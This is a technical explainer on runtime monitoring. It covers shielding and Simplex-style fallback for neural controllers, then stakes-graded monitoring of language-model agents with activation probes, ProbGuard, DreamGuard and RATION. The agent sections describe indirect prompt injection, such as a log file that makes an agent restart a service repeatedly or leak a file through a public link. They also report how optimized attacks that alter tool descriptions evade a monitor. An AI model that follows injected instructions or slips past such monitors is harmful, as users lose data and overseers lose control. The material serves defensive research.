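When a network fails an exact search or a random trial, the check identifies a specific state in which the error is too large. If a semidefinite program, a coverage calculation or a box check fails, the network may still be within its tolerance, because the bound may simply be too loose. It makes sense to start with a fast method, split the regions where it fails, and use the exact search only on what is left. If the exact search finds an excessive error, the designer can still check whether the cost falls in that state, as it did for the power converter.

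If the network is at fault, the usual remedy is to add examples near the failing states and retrain. Sometimes retraining alone is enough. Schwan and colleagues attribute the failures of their networks with 8 to 12 neurons to chance in training, and expect more careful training to fix them. Alsmeier and colleagues retrain or change the training settings until the network meets the limits on its slope and on its error at the examples.

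Retraining can change the action in every state, so the designer has to repeat the whole proof. Statistical checks also need a fresh sample, because a network trained on its own failed trials will do better on those than on new ones. If a designer tests ten networks in turn, each at 99% confidence, the chance that at least one bad network passes can be almost 10%. Keeping the overall confidence at 99% would require 99.9% confidence in each of the ten tests.

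A local repair leaves most of the proof intact. Suppose the robot's network is off by 3 metres at x = 6, where the tolerance is 2.4 metres, and exceeds its tolerance only between 5.8 and 6.2. The designer can subtract

max(0, x − 5) − 2·max(0, x − 6) + max(0, x − 7)

from the network's action. This function rises from zero at 5 metres to one at 6 and returns to zero at 7, and it takes only three additional neurons. The error at 6 metres falls to 2, which is within the tolerance. Outside the interval from 5 to 7 the action is unchanged, so only this interval needs a new check. The check is necessary because the correction could push the error too far in the other direction at some states. With many state variables, it is harder to confine a correction to a small region.

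The designer can also shrink the certified region, but cannot cut out only the failing states, because the system might pass through them. The remaining region must be invariant, so the designer lowers the cost level that bounds it until all failing states are outside. This may exclude many states in which the network works well. If the cost is roughly quadratic and the lowest-cost failing state has half the maximum cost, the region keeps half its area with two state variables, but only 1/64 of its volume with twelve.

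If the failing states are close to the target, the outer boundary can stay where it is. The designer then proves only that the system reaches a small set containing these states, and lets a linear controller take over inside that set. If the failing states are in the middle of the region and excluding everything beyond them would lose too much, the designer can keep the network and add a shield that runs only at the failing states.

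## Switching runtime checks on only where the proof fails

A shield checks every action before the system carries it out. For a small network, this check can take many times longer than computing the action. If an earlier proof covers most states, the shield can stay off in those states without weakening the guarantee. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) developed such a method in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their networks learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), so there is no reference controller to compare them with. The safety requirement applies directly to the action.

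### What it costs to check every action

In Particle World, the simpler of the two test environments, an agent moves through a flat arena towards a target while avoiding obstacles. The network has eight inputs: the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of four directions, and the coordinates of the agent and the target. Its two hidden layers have 16 neurons each. At each step the agent moves in one direction by 0.055 times the network's output, and this distance must not exceed the distance to the obstacle in that direction.

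Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 policies for this task and selected the five best. None of these collided in 100 random trials, but verification found inputs that would make each one hit an obstacle. In separate measurements without a shield, the five policies had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. Trials can easily miss errors this rare. If these rates are per trial, even the worst policy has a 54% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

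A synthesis tool generates the shield from a logical specification, in this case that no collision ever occurs. With the shield on at every step, no policy collided, but each episode took 31 to 40 times as much computing time. The shield replaced only 5 to 11% of the actions, so most checks changed nothing. Even 5% looks high compared with the collision rate without the shield, which was below 1%. One possible reason is that a collision ends the episode, whereas a shielded agent stays next to the obstacle and may propose the same unsafe move again.

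The ratio is so large partly because the network is tiny. It needs 448 multiplications to produce an action, while the shield contains 1,000 logical formulas. For a large robot policy, the check takes much less time than the policy. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements takes 177 milliseconds per call on a small graphics chip, and checking the barrier functions takes 2 milliseconds per step. The programs that detect and name the hazards are slower, at 458 and 1,146 milliseconds, so they run only when the system resets.

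A shield can also add little overhead because most of the work happens in advance. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) reports a total overhead of at most 15% during training. The percentage would probably be higher for a finished network, because training time also includes updating the weights.

### Finding the states that need the shield

Verification-guided shielding starts by splitting the input space into boxes. A tool called ε-ProVe tests the policy on random inputs from each box. If the policy acts safely on all of them, the tool marks the box as probably safe. Otherwise it either splits the box and tests the parts or marks the whole box as unsafe.

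An exact verifier, Marabou, then searches each probably safe box for an input that leads to an unsafe action. If it finds one, the box is marked unsafe too. To save time, this slow search skips the boxes already marked unsafe, since sampling found a violation in each of them. For the five policies, splitting took 4 to 8 minutes and verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours on a cluster with 160 processors. Both steps are done once per policy, before it runs.

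About 60,000 unsafe boxes remained on average in Particle World. At every step, the system must check whether the current state lies in one of them. Comparing each of the eight inputs with its lower and upper bounds in every box takes up to 960,000 comparisons, far more work than running the network. A clustering algorithm therefore merges the unsafe boxes into fewer, larger ones. Corsi and colleagues also tried writing the unsafe boxes as one logical formula and simplifying it, but checking the formula was slightly slower than checking the boxes, so they left it out of their evaluation.

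While the agent runs, the system looks up the current state. If the state lies in an unsafe box, the shield checks the action. Otherwise the agent takes the action without a check.

Merging adds some safe states to the shielded region. Suppose the policy may act unsafely when a distance reading is between 0.010 and 0.020 or between 0.024 and 0.030. The merged interval runs from 0.010 to 0.030, so the shield also checks readings between 0.020 and 0.024, where the policy is provably safe. The extra checks waste time but cannot cause a collision, because the verifier has proved the policy safe for every reading outside the merged interval. If the shielded interval instead ended at 0.028, the policy would act unchecked between 0.028 and 0.030, where it may be unsafe.

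The guarantee therefore requires only that the shield cover every state without a proof, including those in any box on which the verifier runs out of time.

### How much time selective shielding saved

The second environment, Mapless Navigation, is closer to real robotics. A robot navigates to a target without a map, using seven distance readings from a laser scanner (lidar). Corsi and colleagues skipped exact verification to save time, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. Exact verification could only have moved boxes from safe to unsafe, so the shield would probably have been active at least as often.

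The table compares full and selective shielding for all ten policies. Each policy is numbered by the random seed that set its initial weights. Computing times are given as multiples of the time without a shield. The last column comes from a simple model.

| Environment and seed | Shield active | Cost, full shield | Cost, selective shield | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World, 12 | 28.6% | 40.0 | 14.1 | 12.2 |
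| Particle World, 66 | 32.4% | 32.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 |
| Particle World, 239 | 44.5% | 36.3 | 21.5 | 16.7 |
| Particle World, 251 | 37.6% | 31.1 | 13.2 | 12.3 |
| Particle World, 258 | 33.8% | 35.5 | 13.9 | 12.7 |
| Mapless Navigation, 104 | 61.7% | 4.8 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Mapless Navigation, 225 | 53.1% | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Mapless Navigation, 239 | 2.1% | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.07 |
| Mapless Navigation, 243 | 1.3% | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.05 |
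| Mapless Navigation, 310 | 3.4% | 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.12 |

If full shielding costs F, the shield itself adds F − 1. A shield that is active for a share p of the steps should therefore cost

1 + p(F − 1).

For seed 12 of Particle World, this gives 1 + 0.286 × 39 = 12.2, and the measured value was 14.1. For seed 239 of Mapless Navigation, it gives 1 + 0.021 × 3.5 = 1.07, but the measured value was 1.8. The shield accounts for less than a tenth of the extra time there. Most of the rest probably comes from looking up the region, which the system must do at every step even if the shield almost never runs.

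The model underestimates the measured time for all ten policies, by 0.3 to 0.7 in Mapless Navigation and by 0.9 to 4.8 in Particle World. The lookup may not explain the whole gap. Corsi and colleagues point out that the measured time also depends on how many steps an episode takes, and the shield can change that number.

If the lookup takes time c, selective shielding saves time only when c is less than (1 − p)(F − 1). All ten policies met this condition. For a shield that adds only 15% to the running time, though, even the fastest lookup in the table would take longer than running the shield at every step. Merging more boxes lowers c but raises p, so the best amount of merging depends on how much time the shield adds.

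The active share p depends on both the size of the unsafe region and where the policy spends its time. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), which applies the method to larger models, reports a lower rate of replaced actions in an indoor environment than in an outdoor one, even though the certified region was smaller indoors. To estimate the saving, a designer therefore has to run the policy and count its visits to unsafe boxes.

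If the system keeps returning to the same unsafe states, repairing them may take less time than shielding them. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares the two over 200 runs per test case. In one case with new obstacles, repair took 95.7 seconds in total and shielding took 573.2. The repair happens once per obstacle, whereas the shield runs again at every encounter.

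### Letting the state set the time of the next check

Verification-guided shielding consults its map at every step. Event-triggered control skips steps instead. The controller keeps its last action until the state has moved too far from the last measurement. Tabuada's *Event-triggered real-time scheduling of stabilizing control tasks* (2007) uses the condition

‖error‖ ≤ σ‖x‖,

where the error is the difference between the last measured state and the current state x, and σ is a constant that the designer chooses. To avoid confusion with the network's approximation error, we will call this difference the drift. The condition has the same form as Li and You's relative bound. Far from the target, an action based on an old measurement still brings the system closer.

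Suppose a robot approaches its target at a speed, in metres per second, equal to the cube of the last measured distance in metres. If σ is 0.5, it has to measure again when the distance it has moved since the last measurement reaches half its remaining distance to the target. From 2 metres away, it moves at 8 metres per second and has to measure again after 0.083 seconds, when it has moved 0.67 metres and has 1.33 metres left. From 0.5 metres away, it moves at only 0.125 metres per second, and the next measurement is due after 1.33 seconds. In general, the interval after measuring a distance d is 1/(3d²) seconds.

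Each interval reduces the distance by a third, so eight measurements bring the robot from 2 metres to 8 centimetres in about 44 seconds. With a fixed interval of 0.083 seconds, the robot would take about 525 measurements in the same time. A fixed interval of half a second would need far fewer but would fail from 2 metres, because the robot would overshoot to 2 metres on the other side and keep moving between those two points forever.

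Self-triggered control removes the need to monitor the drift between updates. The controller calculates in advance when to take the next measurement, here with the formula 1/(3d²). Anta and Tabuada proved in 2008 that such schedules can guarantee stability with far less processor time than a fixed interval. Their proof requires the dynamics to scale in a regular way with the state, as the robot's speed does.

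The drawback is that the controller cannot react between measurements. If someone pushes the robot just after a measurement at 10 centimetres, the controller will not detect the push for up to 33 seconds, whereas with event-triggering it would do so immediately. *Exploiting isochrony in self-triggered control* (2010) therefore presents self-triggering as an alternative for cases where event-triggering is impossible to implement, and gives robustness as a reason to prefer event-triggering. A designer can limit the delay by capping the interval between measurements.

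Event-triggering can require very frequent measurements near the target, because the permitted drift shrinks to zero there. If wind moves the robot by 1 centimetre per second, the rule allows about half a second between measurements at 1 centimetre from the target, but only 5 milliseconds at a tenth of a millimetre. As with the relative error bound, a floor on the permitted drift solves this, but the robot then only gets close to the target. Even without wind, the dynamics have to be Lipschitz continuous to keep the time between measurements above a fixed minimum, according to the project page *Event-Triggered Embedded Control*.

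A learned controller's approximation error and the effect of the drift must together stay within the same tolerance. For Li and You's cart, the tolerance is at most 0.00118 times the distance from the target, and the MPC's action changes by up to 1.4 times the change in state. If the network's error uses half of the tolerance, the state can drift by only 0.00059/1.4, or about 0.04%, of its distance from the target before the action is too old. The cart moves further than that in a single time step, so under this very conservative proof the controller cannot skip any steps.

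The same idea could let a selective shield look up the state less often. If each input changes by at most 0.055 per step and the current state is 0.3 inside a certified box, the next lookup can wait five steps. This works only if the inputs change gradually. When the agent in Particle World passes the corner of an obstacle, a distance reading can jump from small to large or back within one step, so the system would still have to look up the state at every step there.

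### Monitoring the most critical objects first

Monitoring ordinary software can take just as much computation, but ordinary software has no equations of motion for calculating when the next check is due. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (2025) tested four monitoring algorithms on 1,437 projects, and one algorithm made the projects' tests take 34 times as long on average.

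*Adaptive Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, 2012) sets a limit on monitoring and gives more of it to the parts of the program that are closest to an error. The monitored program was a Linux file system in which several threads, or sequences of instructions, run at the same time. Each data object has a lock, and a thread should access the object's protected fields only while it holds that lock, except to set them up before it first takes the lock. Each thread-object pair has its own monitor.

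To save time, the system monitors only some of the function calls, say 75%, chosen at random. A statistical model, trained on 1,000 recorded sequences of events, estimates what happened in the gaps. Each monitor uses this estimate to calculate the expected number of steps until its object's next violation. The object's criticality is the inverse of that number, so an object 10 steps from an expected violation has a criticality of 0.1. In each thread, the processor's debugging hardware watches the most critical object and reports every access to it, even when other monitoring is off.

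The researchers inserted a faulty access into the file system and measured how often the monitor detected it. For comparison, they ran the system without hardware supervision and with supervision of a randomly chosen object.

| Share of calls monitored | No supervision | Random object | Most critical object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.0% | 57.4% | 50.1% |
| 75% | 31.2% | 69.3% | 79.4% |
| 85% | 34.1% | 72.3% | 85.1% |

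Choosing by criticality helped at monitoring levels of 75% and 85% but did worse than choosing at random at 50%. Most threads had two objects, so a random choice is right about half the time. If we assume that the monitor always recognizes an error on a supervised object, and otherwise does as well as without supervision, then choosing by criticality picked the right object about 70% of the time at 75%, 77% at 85%, and only 35% at 50%. The estimate of which object was critical seems to have been worse than a random guess when half of the calls were missing. Bartocci and colleagues planned to improve their measure of criticality for low monitoring levels.

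More monitoring did not reduce false alarms, either. In an error-free version of the file system, between 17 and 47 monitors reported a likely violation at 75%, depending on the type of supervision, and about 5,500 did at 85%. The researchers had not yet found the cause.

No proof covers the calls that this system skips. The system makes a violation more likely to be noticed, but only after it has happened. The criticality, like the distance to the boundary of a safe set, does not measure how much damage a violation would do.

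### Handing over before recovery becomes impossible

The Simplex architecture keeps a simple trusted controller ready to take over from a complex one, such as a neural network. A decision module chooses which of the two controls the system. *S3A* (2012) describes this as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics among its uses. The trusted controller does not have to perform well, as long as it keeps the system safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its trusted controller performs a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

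A trusted controller is useful only if it takes over in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of recoverable states that is forward invariant under the trusted controller. A common rule is to shrink this set by the furthest the state can move in one time step and switch to the trusted controller as soon as the state leaves the smaller set.

A car that drives towards a wall at 15 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 18.75 metres to stop. If the decision module checks every tenth of a second and the network can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, the car may be 1.5 metres closer and moving slightly faster by the next check. The trusted controller therefore has to take over 20.8 metres from the wall, or 40.1 metres if the module checks only once a second. Checking less often saves computing time but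 leaves the network less room to drive in.

The check itself can be simple, because the designer works out the recoverable set in advance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that one-step-ahead checks need very little computation but are no better than the certificates behind them, and become too conservative if those certificates are restrictive. It also describes a two-stage version, in which the system calculates in more detail whether the trusted controller could still recover, but only when the quick prediction leaves the recoverable set. Verification-guided shielding also limits the detailed calculation to cases where a simpler check fails, but here the system identifies those cases while it runs.

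Proving in advance that the trusted controller is safe can be difficult, especially if it is itself an MPC or a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with runtime checks. The system checks a whole sequence of future commands before accepting it. If the check fails or takes too long, the system falls back on the last sequence that passed. In one of two case studies, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. However, the system again has to run a demanding check while it operates.

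### Wrong readings, wrong models and late checks

Whether a selective shield runs depends on the same sensor readings that the network uses. Suppose a sensor in Particle World reads 0.050 when the obstacle is only 0.040 away. A step of 0.045 passes the proof for this reading, but the agent hits the obstacle. Turning on the shield would not help, since it would check the step against the same reading. The designer has to allow for the sensor error in the requirement, for instance by limiting the step to less than the reading minus 0.010.

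Some obstacles do not appear in the lidar readings. The beams in Mapless Navigation are 30 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of 52 centimetres at a distance of 1 metre, enough to miss a post or a person's leg. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can meet all the requirements and still collide.

An error of this kind may show up as a collision in a state where the shield was off. In Particle World, the proof rules out such collisions if the readings and the model are correct, so a single one shows that the readings or the model are wrong. In Mapless Navigation, which has no exact proof, a collision could also mean that the sampling missed an unsafe action. Recording at every step whether the shield was on is therefore useful. A second sensor can reveal a wrong reading before a collision happens.

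The model of the dynamics can be wrong too. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 37.5 metres to stop. A trusted controller that takes over at 20.8 metres hits the wall at about 10 metres per second, even though it acts correctly. The system can detect the error by comparing each predicted state with the next measurement. In a tenth of a second of full braking, the speed would fall by 0.3 metres per second instead of 0.6. But during an emergency stop this comparison comes too late, so the system must estimate how well the brakes work from gentler braking earlier in the drive, or assume a wet road from the start.

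A check can also begin too late even when the model is right. Suppose the designer calculated the margin for ten checks per second, but the computer is overloaded and runs only one. At 21 metres the car passes the check. A second later it may be 5 metres from the wall and moving at 17 metres per second, when even full braking hardly reduces the impact. A designer can find such delays before they cause a crash by recording how much braking distance is left at each handover. If that distance is less than the car needs, the handover was late, even if the wall turned out to be further away than the sensor indicated.

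Looking one step ahead is enough in Particle World, because the agent has no momentum and can stop at any time. But Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that the action that makes a collision unavoidable may come many steps before it, so blocking only the final unsafe action is not enough. Their method predicts all states the system could reach and looks for unsafe ones. If no alternative action helps at the step where the failure appears, the method goes back one step at a time until it finds a step where a different action would prevent the failure, and changes the controller's action there. This happens before the system runs, so the repaired states need no shield.

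None of this protects against a failure of the checking component. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design covers only faults in the complex controller, and that safety depends on the trusted controller and the decision module working correctly. If all three run on one computer and it freezes, nothing applies the brakes. A separate timer that checks for a signal at every step can detect the freeze, but the brakes must be able to engage without that computer.

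## Grading the monitoring of AI agents by what is at stake

The selective shield in Particle World could stay off in every state that an earlier proof covered. Nobody can certify states this way for a language-model agent, a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, for example to read files, run commands, send emails or make payments. The agent's state includes everything it has read so far, and a single command can do almost anything the computer allows. Developers therefore have to estimate how much harm a mistake would do at each step and decide how closely to check that step.

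### What signals the stakes

The simplest signal of what is at stake is the type of tool. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) had a language model label each tool in advance. A tool counts as "write/execute" if it changes data or triggers an interaction with a third party. The label is coarse, because a tool that writes files gets the same label whether the agent overwrites a draft or the only copy of a customer database.

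What is at stake in a tool call also depends on the call's arguments and the agent's permissions. The same tool can transfer 5 euros or 50,000 euros, and an agent whose account cannot delete records needs no check on deletions. Whether an action can be reversed also depends on the system in which the agent acts. For example, deleting a file matters little if last night's backup contains it.

Some harm builds up over many steps. In an example by Du and colleagues, malicious text in a log file makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link. The last step exposes confidential data, but a monitor that has not tracked the file treats it as routine.

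Another signal comes from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognize interactions in which the model's output, such as medical or investment advice, could have substantial real-world consequences. Probes don't depend on a list of tools, so they also work when the model only gives advice.

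### What each level triggers

The developer then assigns a response to each level of stakes. For an office assistant, the levels might look like this:

| Example action | Response |
|---|---|
| Read a file in the project folder | Log the action |
| Edit a file that has a backup | A cheap monitor checks the action first |
| Run a script from the internet | An expensive monitor reads the whole run so far |
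| Send more emails than such tasks usually need | Hold the action and ask the agent to reconsider |
| Transfer money or delete data without a backup | Ask a person for approval |

A monitor that uses little compute may be a fixed rule or a small classifier, while one that uses more is typically a large language model. Logging an action does not prevent it, so logging suits actions that someone can undo later. Holding an action does less damage than blocking it if the alarm is false, because the agent can still finish the task. RATION blocks a call that violates an explicit user instruction, such as a spending limit, but only holds a call when the agent has done more than is usual for the task.

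Deployed agents already use graded approvals. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists the permission modes of coding agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI among the controls in use. The harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, can allow or block a call based on the tool's name, its arguments and the session so far. Other developers place a gateway between the harness and the tools, such as Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which applies fixed rules to each tool call that passes through it. Du and colleagues at Perplexity suggest that interactive products could ask the user to confirm any call that violates the policy.

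### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worthwhile if it prevents more expected harm than it costs. Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, H the harm it would then do, d the share of wrong actions that the check detects, and c the cost of the check. The rule is to check when

p · H · d > c.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are high-stakes. Each action has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. An error costs 10,000 euros in a high-stakes action and 5 euros in any other. A check costs 1 euro and detects 90% of errors. Checking a high-stakes action saves 0.001 × 10,000 × 0.9 = 9 euros on average, well above the cost of the check. Checking any other action saves less than half a cent on average.

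| Policy | Cost of checks | High-stakes loss | Other loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Check everything | 10,000 | 100 | 5 | 10,105 |
| Check the 100 high-stakes actions | 100 | 100 | 50 | 250 |
| Check only 80 of them | 80 | 280 | 50 | 410 |

In the last row, the classifier that picks out high-stakes actions misses 20 of the 100. The 80 checked actions still lose 1 euro each on average, or 80 euros in total, but the 20 unchecked ones lose 10 euros each on average, or 200 in total. The expected high-stakes loss therefore rises from 100 to 280 euros, although the check itself is as good as before.

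The same figures give a threshold for the classifier. If an action has probability q of being high-stakes, checking it saves 9q + 0.0045(1 − q) euros on average. This exceeds the check's cost of 1 euro when q is above about 11%. The developer should therefore check many actions that are probably harmless, because a missed high-stakes action costs about eight times as much as an unnecessary check.

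The probability of error, p, is the least certain figure in the rule, partly because an attacker can raise it. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, file or email that the agent will read. Across four benchmarks used by Du and colleagues, agents without a defence did what the attacker wanted in 39 to 63% of attacked runs. If p rises to 50% after the agent reads such instructions, a check is worthwhile even for an action with a harm of 5 euros, since it saves 2.25 euros on average, whereas an error rate measured in ordinary use would give no reason to check that action.

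### Reading the stakes from activations

McKenzie and colleagues' best probe gives each token (a word or part of a word) two scores. One estimates how high-stakes the token is, and the other sets its weight when the probe averages these estimates. In one of their examples, "jammer" got a high stakes score, but most of the weight went to "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the text as low-stakes.

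The researchers trained the probes on activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B as it processed synthetic examples generated by GPT-4o. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, tool use and conversations about mental health. The average AUROC was above 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes interaction scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. The probes performed about as well as monitors built from medium-sized language models while using about a millionth of the compute, because the monitored model has already computed the activations.

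A high AUROC does not guarantee that a probe finds most high-stakes cases with few false alarms. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes interactions, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor found 55%. At these rates, the probe in the example above flags 43 high-stakes actions and 99 others. The high-stakes loss is 613 euros, and the total, including checks, is about 804 euros, compared with 1,050 without checks and 250 with a perfect classifier. The language model would lower the total to about 708 euros, excluding the cost of running it. If that cost is more than about 1 cent per action, the language model loses its advantage over the probe.

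Allowing more false alarms lets the probe find more high-stakes cases, and McKenzie and colleagues recommend this when a flag only triggers further analysis. But at a false-alarm rate of 20%, the probe flags 1,980 ordinary actions in the example. Even if it found all 100 high-stakes actions, each follow-up check would have to cost less than about 44 cents to be better than no checking at all. A cheaper monitor therefore needs to sort the flagged cases before a human reviews them.

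The researchers tested a cascade of this kind, in which the probe scores every interaction and passes those closest to the median score to a language model. The final score is the average of the two monitors' scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model as the second stage, passing on 40% of the cases worked as well as running that model on all of them. The cascade nearly matched the strongest monitor, a prompted 70-billion-parameter model, with much less computation. According to McKenzie and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic have explored a similar first stage for detecting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

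The routing rule suits the test data, where half of the interactions are high-stakes and the median lies near the border between high and low stakes. If only 1% were high-stakes, the median interaction would be low-stakes, and a cascade that forwards the middle 10% would spend nearly all of its effort on low-stakes cases. A developer would have to forward the cases near the decision threshold instead.

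The tests were also easier than real use because they left out borderline cases. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, and the researchers removed those it rated between 4 and 7. Hand-written tests revealed other weaknesses. A question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" counted as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it came after a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended use helped considerably.

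### Predicting where a run is heading

The stakes of an action reflect how bad an error would be, but not how likely it is. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates this probability from earlier runs. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is one state of a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. In the paper's example, 31 of 184 recorded steps from one state led to the stove being on, which gives a probability of about 17%.

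The monitor uses these probabilities to calculate how likely the rest of the run is to stay safe. Suppose the stove is on and the robot is in another room. In each step, the robot has an 80% chance of going back and turning the stove off, a 15% chance of staying away, and a 5% chance of reaching an unsafe state. The probability that the run ends unsafely is 0.05/(1 − 0.15), or about 5.9%. If the user has required a 95% chance of staying safe, the monitor intervenes before anything unsafe happens.

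A transition that never occurred in the recorded runs may still be possible. ProbGuard therefore adds a small constant to the count of every transition the domain's rules allow. If a state has four possible successors and the runs contain 40 steps from it, a constant of 1 gives a transition that never occurred a probability of 1/44 instead of zero.

In household tasks, the monitor reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% when it asked the agent to reconsider, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as it did without monitoring. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. In driving simulations, the monitor's longest warning came 15.8 seconds before a violation at a threshold that caused no false alarms, and 38.7 seconds before at a stricter threshold.

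The user sets one threshold for the probability of staying safe, but the decision rule implies a different one for each level of harm. If an intervention costs 1 euro and prevents 90% of violations, it is worthwhile when the probability of staying safe falls below 99.99% for a harm of 10,000 euros, but only below 78% for a harm of 5 euros. Checking the stricter threshold takes far more data. Showing with 99% confidence that a state leads to a violation less than once in 9,000 runs takes about 41,000 runs without a violation. A learned chain may therefore be least reliable for the decisions with the highest stakes.

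DreamGuard tracks the run with a small recurrent network, so it does not need a hand-written list of facts. The network updates a summary of the run after each step and predicts how the proposed action would change it. DreamGuard uses this prediction to estimate two scores, one for whether the action is itself hazardous and one for whether the run is heading towards a hazard. During training, the target for the second score is lower the more steps remain before the hazard. With a decay constant of 2, the target is 1 at one step before the hazard, 0.61 at two steps and 0.37 at three.

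The monitor also averages the second score over time, once with gradually fading weights and once over a recent window. It then combines these averages with the first score so that several weak signals add up. With equal weights of 1, scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 give

1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61.

DreamGuard blocks the action if the first score alone reaches a high threshold, and holds the action if only the combined score reaches its threshold. Otherwise the action passes.

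Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using safe runs. They take the highest score from each run and sort these scores from lowest to highest. With 99 safe runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th score. A new safe run of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. Because the threshold is based on each run's highest score, this limit applies to whole runs, however many steps they have.

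The calibration may not carry over to other kinds of tasks. Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and used the same thresholds on three others.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs detected | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| ASB | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

On AgentDojo, the monitor interrupted almost three in ten safe runs. Even the 3.7% false-alarm rate is uncertain, because the published percentages suggest it comes from one false alarm in only 27 safe test runs. If so, the true rate could be as high as 19%. Lin and colleagues recommend recalibrating the monitor with data from the intended use. They also report that on SafetyDrift it intervened before the first hazardous action in 96% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. It took about 25 milliseconds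 per action, so it can run at every step.

### Limits on accumulated effects

RATION counts what the agent has done instead of predicting what it will do. Before a task starts, a language model extracts the user's explicit limits, such as the permitted recipient of an email, and assigns the task to a category. Each category has a list of permitted tools and three limits, on the number of tool calls, the number of write/execute calls and the amount of text processed. By default, each limit is the 95th percentile of past harmless runs, so about 5% of ordinary runs exceed a given limit and up to 15% exceed at least one.

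When a call would exceed one of these limits, the monitor holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then multiplies the limit by 1.5, so that it doesn't interrupt the agent at every later call. If the limit on write/execute calls is 10, the first hold comes at the 11th call, and the next ones at the 16th, 23rd, 34th and 51st. An agent that goes ahead each time can reach 1,000 such calls after twelve holds. The holds give the agent repeated chances to change course, but they don't cap the total harm. A developer who needs a cap has to set a fixed limit or send repeated holds to a person.

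RATION made attacks succeed less often on all four benchmarks. On DTap, the hardest, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker succeeded fell from 38.7% to 16.5%. On the other three, it fell from between 47% and 63% to at most 1.4%. The agents completed 80.4% of ordinary tasks on DTap with RATION, compared with 80.7% without it.

Most of the improvement came from the user's explicit limits. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, the researchers added the controls one after another:

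| Controls in use | Successful attacks | Attacked tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| User's limits on single actions | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| User's limits on totals added | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| List of permitted tools added | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Limits from past runs added | 1.4% | 57.3% |

The limits from past runs stopped most of the remaining attacks but also appear to have interrupted legitimate work. In the telecom part of DTap, they did not reduce successful attacks. Their exact level mattered little. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded in 1.1% of runs with limits set at the 80th percentile of past runs, 1.4% at the 95th and 1.0% at the highest value.

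Attackers who know RATION's rules succeed more often. When the researchers optimized attacks against it, the success rate in the telecom tasks rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Most of these attacks changed the tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced the rate to 1.2%.

### Comparing a monitor with chance

A monitor that stops a third of all actions at random prevents about a third of the errors, but it also stops about a third of the correct actions. A drop in errors alone therefore doesn't show that a monitor picks out the right cases. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared random stopping with a monitor that stops an agent at its second tool error, or if its answer contains a number that no tool returned. The monitor takes only 7 microseconds per run, but on three open-weight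 models its choices were no better than random.

| Model | Tasks stopped | Wrong answers among stopped tasks | Wrong answers among all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 45% | 55% |
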